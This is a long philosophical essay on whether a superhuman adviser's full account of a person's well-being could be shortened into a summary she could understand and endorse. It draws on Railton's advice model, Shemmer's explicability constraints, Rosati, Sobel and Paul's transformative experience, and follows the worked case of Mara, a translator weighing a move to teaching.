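# Whether a superhuman account of a person's good can be made comprehensible to that person

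## What the question asks

Philosophers of well-being study what makes a life go well for the person living it. Suppose a mind far more capable than any human worked out what is good for one particular person, using more information and finer distinctions than she could hold in mind. The question is whether anyone could shorten that account into something she could judge for herself, and whether agreeing to the short version would mean she had agreed to the whole. No such account exists yet, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from philosophical work on well-being, consent and testimony, from research on compression and verification, and from studies in which people look at portraits of their own values.

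Mara, a hypothetical forty-year-old, works as a translator in a large city. A superhuman adviser has studied her history, health and working days, and the town where she grew up. It tells her she would be better off leaving her job to teach in that town, and bases this advice on 245 weighted considerations. Mara can follow about ten of them, such as the rent, the pay and her mother's age, but has only the adviser's word for the rest.

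The *full account* of a person's good is the complete statement of what is good for that person and why, and it is too large or too fine-grained for them to hold in mind. Mara's consists of the 245 considerations, their weights and the way they combine. A *summary* is a shorter statement drawn from the full account for her to evaluate. A one-page summary of ten considerations is *lossy*, because nobody could recover the other 235 from it. A *verdict* is what she should choose in a given case, according to the account, such as "Leave the city and teach." A *reason* is a consideration that, according to the account, counts for or against an option. For example, the lower rent counts for going and the lower pay counts against it.

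### What an account of a person's good is

Such an account deals with what philosophers call prudential value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses the words "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of prudential value into three kinds. Hedonists say that the best life for someone is the happiest one, desire-fulfilment theorists say that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires, and objective list theorists say that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Mara's adviser could have used any of these theories and still ended up with 245 considerations.

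An account of Mara's good differs from a forecast of what she will do. A good forecaster might be nearly certain that she will stay in the city without knowing whether staying is good for her. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* gives ordinary examples of people knowingly acting against their own good, such as a man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or who takes revenge when he knows that his true interest lies in reconciliation. Sidgwick thought that the man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so the thought of them does too little to change what he wants. The record of Mara's past choices, however long, can therefore be used to test a prediction of her behaviour, but it cannot by itself settle a claim about her good.

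The account covers only what would make Mara's own life better for her, so it is not a moral theory. The town may be short of teachers, and that may give her a moral reason to go, but it belongs in the account only so far as going would be good for her. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, separates a person's good from morality more sharply than many readers will like. He allows that some people might have interests in things that others find wrong or repulsive, and he would rather call such things morally bad than deny that they could be part of anyone's good. A truthful account of Mara's good might therefore include things she would disapprove of in someone else.

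### From desires to informed desires

The simplest desire theory identifies a person's good with whatever she wants, but it fails when she lacks relevant information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. He also describes a person who has no wish to taste pineapple but would love it if he did. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, found an apparent consensus among defenders of desire theories that the desires that count are those people would have under suitable conditions, not those they actually have. If the conditions include knowing all the relevant facts, the theory is a *full-information account*.

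Sidgwick reached his version in steps. What a man desires is only apparent good, since it may disappoint him when he gets it. The desirable is what he would desire if it were within his reach and he had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. But a thing can be exactly as he imagined it and still have bad consequences, so the forecast has to cover those too. It is also not enough that he never regrets the choice, because some conduct changes people's desires until they prefer their lesser good, and a man can live until death as a contented pig. Sidgwick therefore set the standard at the moment of choice: a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, all the consequences of every course open to him. He admitted that it is somewhat paradoxical to say that people commonly mean anything so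 elaborate, and he himself preferred to add that reason dictates the pursuit of this good. By his argument about regret, if Mara moves and is glad of it five years later, her gladness does not prove that the move was good for her, because the move may have changed what she is glad about.

The twentieth-century American philosopher Richard Brandt relied on criticism of desires. Loeb (1995) reports that he counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the greatest possible correction by facts and logic. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) retells an example of Brandt's that is close to Mara's situation. A Harvard professor is weighing an offer from Los Angeles, and Brandt recommends that he ask himself whether he would prefer the new position after cognitive psychotherapy.

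Sobel argues that the wishes of such a remote figure carry authority because a desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not for that object. If Mara wants to stay because she pictures a circle of friends that broke up years ago, she wants the city as it was when they were still together.

### Railton's advice model

Shemmer's reconstruction sets demanding conditions for the informed person. She has full information about all the lives open to her, the capacity to understand it, experience of each of those lives, and instrumental rationality, which means choosing effective means to her ends. Someone who meets these conditions may no longer want what suits the person she started as. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed counterpart has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving complicated theorems. The counterpart wants a hard problem to work on,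 which has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

Railton's solution is to ask what a person's fully informed self would want his actual self to want, if the informed self were to find himself in the actual self's condition and circumstances. The *actual self*, A, is the person as he is now, with his present knowledge and abilities. The *fully informed self*, A+, is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and faultless means-end reasoning. What A+ wants for himself does not determine A's good. A+ has no use for more information, for example, since he already has it all, but he may well want A to look for some. In Railton's rough gloss, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". Philosophers call this version the *advice model*.

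Railton illustrates the model with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which introspection often fails to detect, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but he might still want Lonnie to want them. On Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his condition, his tastes and ability to acquire new ones, and the effects of each drink. Lonnie-Plus's wish reflects those facts but doesn't make the liquids good for Lonnie. A friend could therefore tell Lonnie what Lonnie-Plus would want without telling him the facts behind it.

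Shemmer objects that what the adviser wants for a person may serve the adviser's own goals rather than the person's good. If John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, that reflects John's goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, a fully informed Mara might want something for the actual Mara that serves a goal only the informed Mara has. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting a person's well-being, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

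### A standard set by someone who knows more

None of this requires a machine, because an A+ with unlimited powers is already a superhuman mind, though an imaginary one. The ordinary A has to decide whether to accept A+'s standard. Sobel mentions the common complaint that it would be impossible to know much about what a highly idealised person would want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, bases an argument on the same difficulty. In Zhuang's example, David, also miserable in a foreign country, wants to turn on a radio that carries only boring news, and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. It is unclear whether anyone can tell that David-Plus, his idealised self, would want him to go to the festival.

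Lonnie's case was easy because he already wants to feel better and clear liquids are a means to that. If listening to music is good for David in itself, no further aim of his explains why. Zhuang argues that observers could then work out what David-Plus would prefer only if they already knew that music was good for David. Railton's defenders can reply that facts about David's good may exist even if no one knows them. Zhuang thinks this reply is circular because it ultimately makes David's good depend on what David thinks is good. Even if the reply succeeds, it defends only the definition and gives David no way to learn what is good for him. An adviser like Mara's would help, because someone near the informed standpoint could then report from it, but Mara would still need the report in a form she could use.

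Railton needs such reports to have an effect. He wants a person's good to connect with her motives, and he bases the connection on a psychological tendency. Someone who became "genuinely and vividly convinced" that full reflection did not support a desire would presumably feel that this counted against acting on it. A sentence about dehydration would probably be enough to convince Lonnie, but it is harder to explain how Mara could become vividly convinced by 235 considerations that she cannot follow.

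### Three gaps between the person and the account

Shemmer's list of conditions names information, the capacity to understand it, and experience separately, and Mara may fall short in each.

The account may contain too much information. Each consideration might be easy to understand on its own while the whole remains too much to grasp, especially if the considerations affect one another. The ten considerations that Mara can follow form 45 pairs, but 245 considerations form 29,890. The obvious remedy is to shorten the account, but that means leaving some of the information out.

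Or Mara may lack the distinctions that the account draws. She says she is tired of her work, but the account may separate several states that she calls "tired", including one that lifts after a holiday and another that deepens with each year in the same job. Until she can tell these states apart in her own life, she will learn little from a sentence that mentions them. Shortening the account does not help, because she needs to be taught the distinctions, and that makes the explanation longer.

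The account may also refer to experiences Mara has not had. Some are easy to supply. If she has never tasted pineapple, one bite will show her what it is like. Sobel's example of a first kiss is harder, because a person who tried many possible first kisses to compare them could no longer experience the next one as a first. He raised this as a difficulty even for the fully informed self, who was supposed to have a perfect forecast of every option. A week in a classroom might show Mara part of what teaching would be like for her, but other parts may depend on years of experience that she cannot sample.

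Railton warns that giving a person the information and abilities needed to establish his interests may change his psychology and therefore the interests themselves, much as reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses. If Mara learned enough to understand the account of her good, the account might need revising.

### Faithfulness, reach and trust

Whether anyone can shorten the account faithfully depends on what the summary must preserve. A summary is *verdict-preserving* over a stated range of cases if it gives the same verdicts as the full account in those cases. It is *reason-preserving* if it also shows which considerations produce those verdicts, and how. For example, the sentence "teach in your home town" preserves the verdict in one case but none of the reasons for it.

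A separate question is whether Mara's approval of a summary extends to the full account. *Endorsement* is a person's considered approval of an account as a statement of their own good. Suppose Mara approves of the move as a way to see more of her mother, then learns that the account gives the most weight to getting her away from a friend she loves. She may well withdraw her approval. She had given *endorsement under a description*, which is approval of something as presented in one way and may not extend to the same thing presented in another.

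She might also approve of the account without understanding much of it, because the adviser has earned her trust. The adviser could have earned it on *judgeable cases*, choices she can evaluate competently without the account's help, such as which of two flats to rent. It remains open whether approving on that basis counts as endorsing the account or only as trusting its author.

Philosophers and others hold four main views on these questions. The first is that a person's good must be explicable to that person. Shemmer derives this limit from what an informed self could justify to her or to someone she has reason to trust. The second is that part of a person's good cannot be explained in advance, because she can understand it only by living through it. The third, more hopeful view is that a person can learn to understand the account in stages, each within reach of the one before. The fourth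 is that good reasons to rely on the account are enough. Proposals for "extrapolated volition", in which a machine would act on what people would want if they knew more, assume something like this. Some of these views are compatible. For example, Mara could hold that no one can explain the worth of teaching to her beforehand and also that a trustworthy adviser is enough for this part of her good.

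## The view that a person's good must be explicable to that person

On the first of the four views, something is part of Mara's good only to the extent that someone could make it intelligible to her. If the case for teaching rests partly on considerations that no one could ever explain to her, those considerations do not count, and if the case fails without them, the move is not good for her. Her good can include things she does not know about today. Lonnie did not know he was dehydrated, but clear liquids were still good for him, because one sentence would have explained why.

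### A good that leaves its owner cold

The case for the view begins with Railton's claim that what is valuable for a person in itself must connect with something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. Denying this, he says, means accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, quotes a similar thought from Velleman. Velleman holds that moral norms take no account of individual temperament, but a person's own good is tailored to him, and it would be very odd for him to say that his own good was not for him.

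Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, illustrates the claim with the case of Samia, who writes for a newspaper only to earn a living. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it. Various people nonetheless say that being a writer is intrinsically good for her, now, as she is. Hawkins finds this incredibly hard to believe. It would hardly be more believable if a superhuman adviser insisted on it and added that Samia could never understand the reason.

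The general requirement, which philosophers call *internalism about a person's good*, is that something can be good in itself for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. The difficulty is deciding what "capable" means.

### Rosati's two tiers

The philosopher Connie Rosati developed the fullest version of the requirement in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). According to Sarch, she began with simpler versions and found each inadequate. *Simple internalism* requires only that the person could care about the thing in some circumstances, which excludes almost nothing. Even if only a lobotomy could make a man care about making money, making money could still be good for him. *Strict internalism* requires that the person could care about the thing without any marked change in her present condition. This excludes too much, because her present condition may be what stops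 her from caring.

Rosati's solution, *two-tier internalism*, sets two conditions, which Hawkins spells out. For teaching to be good for Mara, it must first be true that, under ideal conditions for judging such things, she would want her actual self to teach if she considered the matter as someone about to take her actual self's place. Second, under ordinary decent conditions (awake, sober, and not delusional, overcome by strong emotion or clinically depressed), the actual Mara must care about what she would want under the ideal ones. Rosati means this as a test that anything good for a person must pass, not as a definition of a person's good in terms of desire. Rosati believes there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject desire theories of welfare altogether.

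Rosati's earlier paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), used the same idea against full-information accounts. In the formulation Shemmer quotes, the news that you would want something under full information must "have pull for you", even if the thing itself still leaves you unmoved. The news might have no pull for Mara, who could hear that her fully informed self wants her to teach and reply that a woman with such different abilities and experiences isn't really her. Rosati was unsure how much this proved. She thought the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led the actual person to look for a better view. But she also pointed out that informing someone so completely would change her personality in many ways, and nobody could be sure that she wouldn't acquire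 repugnant traits.

Two-tier internalism does not imply that a person's good must be explicable to that person. It requires Mara to care what she would want if she knew everything, and she could care about that while understanding nothing about teaching. Someone who thinks her good must be intelligible to her, and not only able to engage her, has to explain why being told what her informed self wants is not enough. Shemmer argues that it is not enough, and is careful not to presuppose internalism.

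### Three constraints on an informed adviser

Shemmer's worry that an informed adviser might serve her own goals points to a gap in Railton's advice model, which gives the informed self no standard for deciding what to want for the actual self. Telling her to recommend whatever she wants for herself, except things the actual self would not enjoy (such as expensive wine for someone with an untrained palate), would be circular because it relies on a notion of pleasure or well-being. Requiring her to be benevolent would be circular for the same reason.

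He therefore proposes three constraints on any reading of the model. The *reasonability constraint* requires the informed self to have good reason to want the actual self to have a given desire. The *minimal autonomy constraint* forbids the informed self to give advice that the actual self could not, even in principle, reasonably accept. Advice is acceptable in principle if there could be someone whom the actual self reasonably trusts and who could see the justification for it. Advice that fails this test "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". The *determinacy constraint* requires the procedure to yield a definite answer, at least in principle, because the theory provides no other way to determine what the person's good is.

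The argument depends mostly on the second constraint. One objection is that autonomy is one good among many, and people often sensibly trade it for others. Shemmer agrees that they do, and says the informed self may advise a step that reduces the actual self's autonomy somewhat, as long as she can justify the loss.

### Four readings of Railton

Shemmer then tests four readings of the advice model on the case of a man who dislikes bitter lemonade but is about to drink a glass of it, believing it is gin.

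On the simplest reading, his informed self wants him, just as he is, to want not to drink it. But he wanted to drink it a second ago, and what he knows has not changed. The new desire would have no connection with his plans or beliefs, and Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to wish this on anyone unless the stakes were extreme. A defender might say that nobody has to carry out the wish, because it is only a way of stating what is good for the man. Shemmer replies that a full-information theory cannot say this. It defines his good by the informed self's wish, so the wish has to make sense before anyone knows what his good is.

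The informed self could perhaps imagine that the actual person has all her information, and then ask what to want for him. That removes the break between them, but only by turning him into her. What is good for him then becomes whatever is good for someone with her knowledge and experience, which brings back the problem of Shemmer's labourer and his theorems.

On a third reading, the informed self wants him to have the desire once he learns that his informed self wants him to have it. He hears that his informed self wants him to leave the glass alone, and because he wants to follow that self's wishes, his desire changes for a reason he can understand. This reading is better, but it still gives the informed self no standard for choosing which desires to recommend.

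The fourth reading keeps the disclosure and adds the standard that the informed self may want for him only desires it would be rational for him to adopt on learning that she wants him to adopt them. Whether adopting them would be rational depends on whether she could justify them to him, or to someone he could reasonably trust. Shemmer finds only this reading of the four coherent and determinate, and it makes explicability part of what it is for something to be good for a person.

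To see what it allows, he imagines a message arriving from the informed self. The recipient would have reason to be suspicious, since he would have to believe that the sender is himself at another time, is fully informed and rational, and really wants this for him. He would also have to believe that the sender has a justification and has taken his autonomy into account. Shemmer grants the sender's identity and knowledge for the sake of argument and asks only about the desire and its justification. If the glass holds petrol, there is no difficulty, since somebody can test the liquid and the man would rather not die. Loeb opens *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) with changes of mind that can also be explained in a sentence: a thirsty man loses his desire for a drink on learning that it is poison, and a philosopher who dreams of being a lifeguard becomes less keen on the idea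 when he learns what lifeguards earn.

### What the informed self cannot justify

Suppose the man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self, who has tried vanilla, wants him to want vanilla. Shemmer argues that the informed self cannot justify this to him, and derives three limits on the informed self's advice from cases like this.

One limit excludes experiences that have no link to the actual self's aims. If a person's informed self tastes two flavours and comes to prefer vanilla, the tasting causes the preference but does not justify it. It could justify advising the person to choose vanilla only through an aim that he already has or should have. If a student wants to pass an exam and his informed self knows that his way of studying will make him fail, he can recognise the ground for that self's advice. Advice to choose vanilla has no such ground, though one might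 object that the person would also prefer vanilla if he tried it. Shemmer replies that if this objection assumes that everyone has a standing desire for pleasure, it brings back the notion that desire theories were meant to explain, and that if it relies on the preference he would form after tasting, it fails because, on a desire theory, a preference that he lacks cannot make anything good for him. A hedonist, or anyone else who thinks that pleasure is good whether or not people want it, has no reason to accept either reply.

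Even where there is a suitable aim, Shemmer excludes experiences that nobody else can verify. Suppose a man once felt a particular delight at an ice cream and would like to feel it again. His informed self reports that mango produces the same delight. Neither he nor anyone he trusts could check, even in principle, that the two delights feel alike, so Shemmer concludes that it would be unreasonable for him to change his desires on that basis. This seems too strict, because people reasonably order the dish that a friend with similar tastes recommends, even though nobody can check the friend's delight either.

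The last limit is that the informed self's preferences can shift, since her experiences do not dictate them and each further moment of life gives her a new experience. If her advice shifts too, the actual self has no determinate good. If her advice stays fixed, it cannot rest on her shifting preferences, but only on the actual self's own aims, or the aims he should have, together with publicly available information about how to achieve them.

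These limits would leave much of the account of Mara's good intact but exclude one part. The lower rent serves her aim of having money left at the end of the month, and anyone can look up the rent. But suppose the most important consideration is the satisfaction teachers come to feel, after some years, when former pupils stop them in the street, and Mara has never wanted anything like that. This satisfaction isn't connected to any of her present aims, and neither she nor anyone she trusts can verify how it would feel to her. On Shemmer's fourth reading, even an adviser that could confidently predict she would feel this satisfaction would have to leave it out.

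### The film and the island

Shemmer tests the fourth reading against ordinary judgments and finds that it fails to match them. A man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him want something subtler and less violent, and he has a terrible time. He would have had a better evening at a drama, and his informed self, who has also seen the Bond film, knows this. But the only thing anyone could have told him beforehand that would have made it reasonable for him to switch is that the film was bad or was not an action film, and neither was true. On the fourth reading, then, the drama was not part of his good, though most people would say that it was.

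The example works only if nothing in the man's past pointed to the outcome. If he had walked out of his last five action films in the same mood, a friend could have told him so, and that would have been a public reason connected with his wish for a pleasant evening. But some choices have no such record, and the example holds for those.

In Shemmer's other, harsher example, a man hates homosexuals, liberals and intellectuals, and the hatred is part of his deepest feelings and desires as well as his beliefs. His informed self has lost the prejudice after being stranded on an island for two weeks with a gay man, and wants to move to San Francisco. The informed self thinks the actual man's bigotry is holding back his happiness, and most readers will agree. But the actual man has no grounds for accepting this and can only conclude that his informed self has gone out of his mind. The people he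 trusts would probably not help him either, since his prejudice affects whom he trusts. The explicability view therefore implies that a life without the hatred is no part of this man's good. It also implies that the more thoroughly a prejudice shapes someone's desires, the less his good can include being rid of it.

Shemmer leaves open whether these cases should lead us to give up the analysis of well-being in terms of fully informed desires, or to keep it and revise our ordinary judgments. A defender of the explicability view revises the judgments and accepts that the drama was not yet good for the man before he had seen the Bond film. That counts against the view, because the man comes out of the cinema wishing he had seen the drama.

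### Whether the good has to engage anyone in advance

Rosati gave five arguments for the internalist premise, but Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, contends that all five fail. One of them appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Roughly, if a person ought to care about what is good for her, she must be able to. Even if that argument worked, it would not specify the conditions under which she must be able to care, which was the problem with simple internalism. Sarch also argues that two-tier internalism is false, because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

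A case that Hawkins borrows from the philosopher Guy Fletcher illustrates how a theory can fail to meet the requirement. Miserable Maud is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, her best course may be to start changing her religious beliefs so that she can enjoy more of her life. She could know exactly how much pleasure this would bring her and still have no motivation to do it. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for Maud, and it does not guarantee that she cares what a better informed Maud would want.

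Hawkins keeps the thought behind Samia's case but applies it only to good that a person already has. If something is good in itself for a person now, and she is aware of it, then she must respond to it positively now or have some continuing attachment to it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known. Writing fails this test for Samia. A good that a person could have in the future doesn't need to meet this condition. Hawkins's example is Miserable Martha, an artist whose recurring depressions feed her work. A drug would end them, alter her personality slightly and make her art worse, and Hawkins stipulates that the life with the drug would be the best one open to her. Martha might know all the facts about that life and still not be drawn to it, even between depressions, especially if she cannot identify with the person who would be living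 it. Hawkins sees nothing wrong with a theory that allows that life to be best for her anyway.

This objection is more damaging than the failure of Rosati's arguments, because it explains why the explicability view is attractive without assuming that the view is true. If Mara came to love teaching, her good as a teacher would not be alien to her, even if no one could have explained it to her while she was still translating. A defender of the view can reply that requiring only that a good please her once she has it does too little to protect the person she is now, since a lobotomy might also leave her pleased. Hawkins can answer that her condition is only a necessary one, so it does not imply that everything a changed person likes was good for the person before the change. But she then needs some other way to tell a good transformation from a bad one, and the explicability view at least offers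 a test.

Shemmer's argument does not depend on internalism, so Sarch's criticisms do not affect it. Its weak point is the step from what an adviser may recommend to what is good for the person advised. It seems right that an adviser may not press on Mara what it cannot justify to her, but what it withholds could still be good for her. Shemmer can take the step only because he reads Railton as holding that the informed self's wish makes something good for the actual self. Objective list theorists do not accept that claim. Railton may not have to accept it either, since he says that Lonnie-Plus's wish merely reflects facts about Lonnie, and those facts would be the same even if Lonnie-Plus could not justify the wish to anyone.

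### Someone the person trusts

Shemmer concedes that the actual self need not understand the justification, as long as there could be someone who understood it and whom the actual self has good reason to trust. Mara cannot combine 245 considerations, but an accountant might follow the forty that concern money, and a doctor might tell apart two kinds of tiredness that Mara confuses. The account's size alone is therefore no reason to cut anything from it. Shemmer's limits apply to experiences that nobody else can check and that serve none of Mara's aims, which would be a problem even in an account with only three considerations.

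Shemmer's wording does not require the trusted party to be human. If Mara had good reason to trust a second mind as capable as the adviser, that mind could see the whole justification, and the autonomy constraint would no longer exclude anything merely for being too complicated. The account would still hardly be explicable to Mara herself. The clause about the trusted party also brings in the fourth view, which concerns whether she could have good reason for such trust.

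He could drop the clause and insist that the person herself must understand. But then the less schooling she had, the fewer things could be good for her, and a patient who could not follow the pharmacology of his heart pills would have to conclude that they did him no good. The patient can understand the sentence "these lower your risk of a heart attack" without knowing any pharmacology, and it connects with an aim he certainly has, but he has only his doctor's word that it is true.

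## The view that part of a person's good cannot be explained in advance

Shemmer's limits would remove from Mara's account the satisfaction teachers feel when former pupils stop them in the street. People who hold the second view would leave it in, because they think it could be part of her good even though nobody can make her understand it while she is still a translator. They can agree with Hawkins that she must respond to it once she has it, but they doubt that an explanation beforehand could always show her why. Philosophers have offered several different arguments for this doubt, and a superhuman adviser could answer some better than others.

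### Lives that nobody can compare from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable, largely because nobody could compare whole lives. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong forum post co-written by crazy88, identifies two claims behind the argument: that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

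Suppose Mara's fully informed self has to compare twenty more years of translating with twenty years of teaching. If she lives the translating life first, she starts teaching with twenty extra years of translating behind her, which Mara would not have if she moved now. Sobel therefore considers an amnesia model, in which the informed self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. He thinks this is the most plausible way to give her the experience she needs, but that it also fails. Remembering the teaching years alongside many other lives may be very different from living them. The process might also drive her insane. A defender could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through the process may be too unlike Mara to set the standard for Mara's good.

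Rosati objects to the common idea that people could evaluate their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. Her objection concerns character more than memory, and Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates it with a choice between ice cream flavors. Someone who chooses licorice over peach does not acquire different tastes by choosing. But a person who wonders whether to become more attentive to other people's feelings or to settle into "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which sensibilities to develop, and normally she must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

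Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require all information. She might accept a theory on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. But for Mara, that theory would exclude whatever she is incapable of knowing, which would bring it close to the explicability view.

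Sobel and Rosati both think that people's limits are part of why they value things. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A translator may love the exact word partly because she has spent her career trying to find it, and someone who had lived every life might not love it the same way.

One reply is that Sobel asks for too much precision. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, rejects what he takes to be a key premise, that the procedure for judging lives must never make a mistake. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis compares lives in pairs, with a point system for ties and circular rankings. Campbell accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do when they rank flavours of ice cream. A reader of the outline adds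 that if some well-informed versions of a person favour one life and some favour another, perhaps neither life is better, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. These replies work when the difficulty is a lack of precision, but they help less if a translator's values reliably favour translating and a teacher's reliably favour teaching.

### A mind that models each life separately

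Mara's adviser would not have to live these lives itself. The LessWrong post discusses coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 version of the proposal that a machine act on people's informed wishes. For a single person, the machine might simulate many versions of her that start at different times and develop along different paths. It would then appoint some of them to a parliament, where they vote and make trades.

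No member of this parliament has to live two lives or forget one. The voting also offers an answer to another of Sobel's objections, that a person's informed selves at different times might give conflicting advice. As crazy88 and a co-author concede, no member has the experience to compare its life with all the others, so members may overvalue or undervalue parts of their own lives. The post treats this as possibly fatal to a definition of a person's good, but not necessarily to a method of finding out about it, which only has to be accurate enough. One commenter asks why a parliament should be able to settle comparisons within one person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to comparisons between people.

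Another commenter, who calls himself Eliezer and is presumably Yudkowsky, suggests that the machine could work from abstract models of the lives, which would let it consider all of them without forgetting any. He also denies that the view from inside a life is always correct. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want a machine to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer it to judge the future experiences by his current values, including his current view of having new desires fulfilled.

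So an adviser that models every life separately avoids the problems with amnesia, but it still has to decide how much each point of view should count. Suppose Mara as an experienced teacher would give teaching 8 out of 10 and translating 5, while Mara as an experienced translator would give teaching 4 and translating 7. If both use the scale in the same way and their scores count equally, teaching and translating both average 6. Giving either Mara slightly more weight makes her own career score higher, and the adviser can't learn from either life which weighting to use.

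The adviser's report to Mara does not avoid the original problem, because she reads it as a translator. She can look at the four scores, ask how the adviser weighted them, and object if the weighting seems unfair. But she cannot see translating as the experienced teacher sees it, so she cannot tell whether the 5 reflects something the teacher has learned or only a loss of interest. Shemmer would presumably discard a score like this, because the adviser cannot reliably convey the basis for it to her. On the second view, the score might be correct and important even though Mara cannot assess it.

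### No neutral way to present the facts

Mara might get every fact she needs and still respond differently depending on how the adviser presents them. Velleman raised this problem for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, in which a patient repeatedly and vividly represents the relevant facts to himself. Velleman objects that the patient's response can depend on how he represents the facts, and the instruction to do so vividly does not specify which representation to use.

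Suppose the adviser expects Mara's mother to live another nine years, and Mara visits her twice a year. The adviser could tell Mara about the nine years, or that if she stays in the city she will probably see her mother about eighteen more times. Neither statement is misleading, and anyone who knows how often Mara visits can work out the second from the first, but the second will probably affect her more.

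The starting point of a description can matter too. A commenter using the name Eliezer mentions the finding that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose moving to the town would cost Mara 600 euros a month in pay and save her 500 in rent. If losses count double, the move feels like a gain of 500 and a loss of 1,200, or 700 worse. If the adviser instead asks her to imagine that she has already settled in the town and is thinking of returning to the city, the return feels like a gain of 600 and a loss of 1,000, or 400 worse. Each description makes her want to stay where it places her, although she would actually be 100 euros a month better off in the city.

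He would have the machine convert these judgments about gains and losses into judgments about outcomes. He thinks it would have to do this anyway, because experimenters can make people's preferences circular by manipulating the starting point. He answers Sobel's worry the same way. Sobel worries that an informed self used to near-perfection might see the actual person's life as so limited that she would be better off dead. A machine that judged outcomes directly would not treat Mara's life as a fall from its own position. But this changes only how the machine evaluates her options. Mara still has to read a description of the move, and the starting point used in that description may still influence her.

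The adviser could perhaps do without a neutral presentation by showing Mara several and seeing which of her preferences stay the same. If she wants to move after reading both descriptions of the money, her choice does not depend on where each description starts. Brandt's procedure has a similar safeguard, since it counts only those effects on a person's desires that come from the content of the information. But content is hard to separate from presentation. When Mara reacts to the figure of eighteen visits, she may be reacting to rhetoric, or she may have understood for the first time what nine years amounts to. Anyone who dismisses her reaction as an effect of wording has already judged what matters.

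The account can also be presented in far too many ways to try them all. With only two ways to describe each of 245 considerations, the adviser could write more than 10<sup>73</sup> versions without changing the order. It might predict how Mara would respond to all of them and tell her that her preference was stable, but she would be relying on its prediction.

### Values that a person learns by living through them

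In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches someone what durian tastes like but otherwise leaves her unchanged. Having a first child may also change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative in the full sense when it does both.

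People usually make a large decision by imagining how each option would turn out, judging how good that would be for them, and allowing for how likely it is. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child cannot do this for parenthood, because she does not know what it would be like for her and so cannot judge its value. Even if she could, having the child might change what she values. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally if she wants to discover the new life and who she will become in it, rather than to obtain an outcome whose value she already knows.

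Teaching is a less extreme case than parenthood, but Mara would not learn from a week in a classroom what it is like to meet an adult she taught to read twenty years earlier.

A natural reply is that other people can tell her. Someone who has never broken a leg knows from others that it is bad, without knowing exactly how it feels. She might likewise learn from testimony whether something is good or bad for her without learning how it feels. *Against utilitarianism* discusses the 2006 doctoral thesis of Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. He thinks a judge who knew enough facts about a life could assess it flawlessly without taking the point of view of the person living it.

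Paul replies that other people's reports may not fit the person who is deciding. If eighty out of a hundred translators who became teachers are glad they did, Mara still does not know whether she would be one of the eighty. A superhuman adviser could do much better by comparing her only with people who resemble her in the ways that matter, or by predicting her response directly. Paul also objects that someone who decides an intimate matter by relying on others' reports is no longer choosing from her own point of view. More accurate predictions would not answer this objection, but it concerns how Mara makes the choice, so the adviser's verdict could still be true.

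A more serious problem with the testimony reply is that a transformative experience changes the witnesses too. The heroin addict also testifies that his choice was worth it. As Sidgwick's argument about regret implied, a person's lasting satisfaction with a choice does not prove that it was good for her. Experienced teachers judge teaching by standards they acquired while teaching, so Mara needs some reason to think their standards improved before she relies on their testimony.

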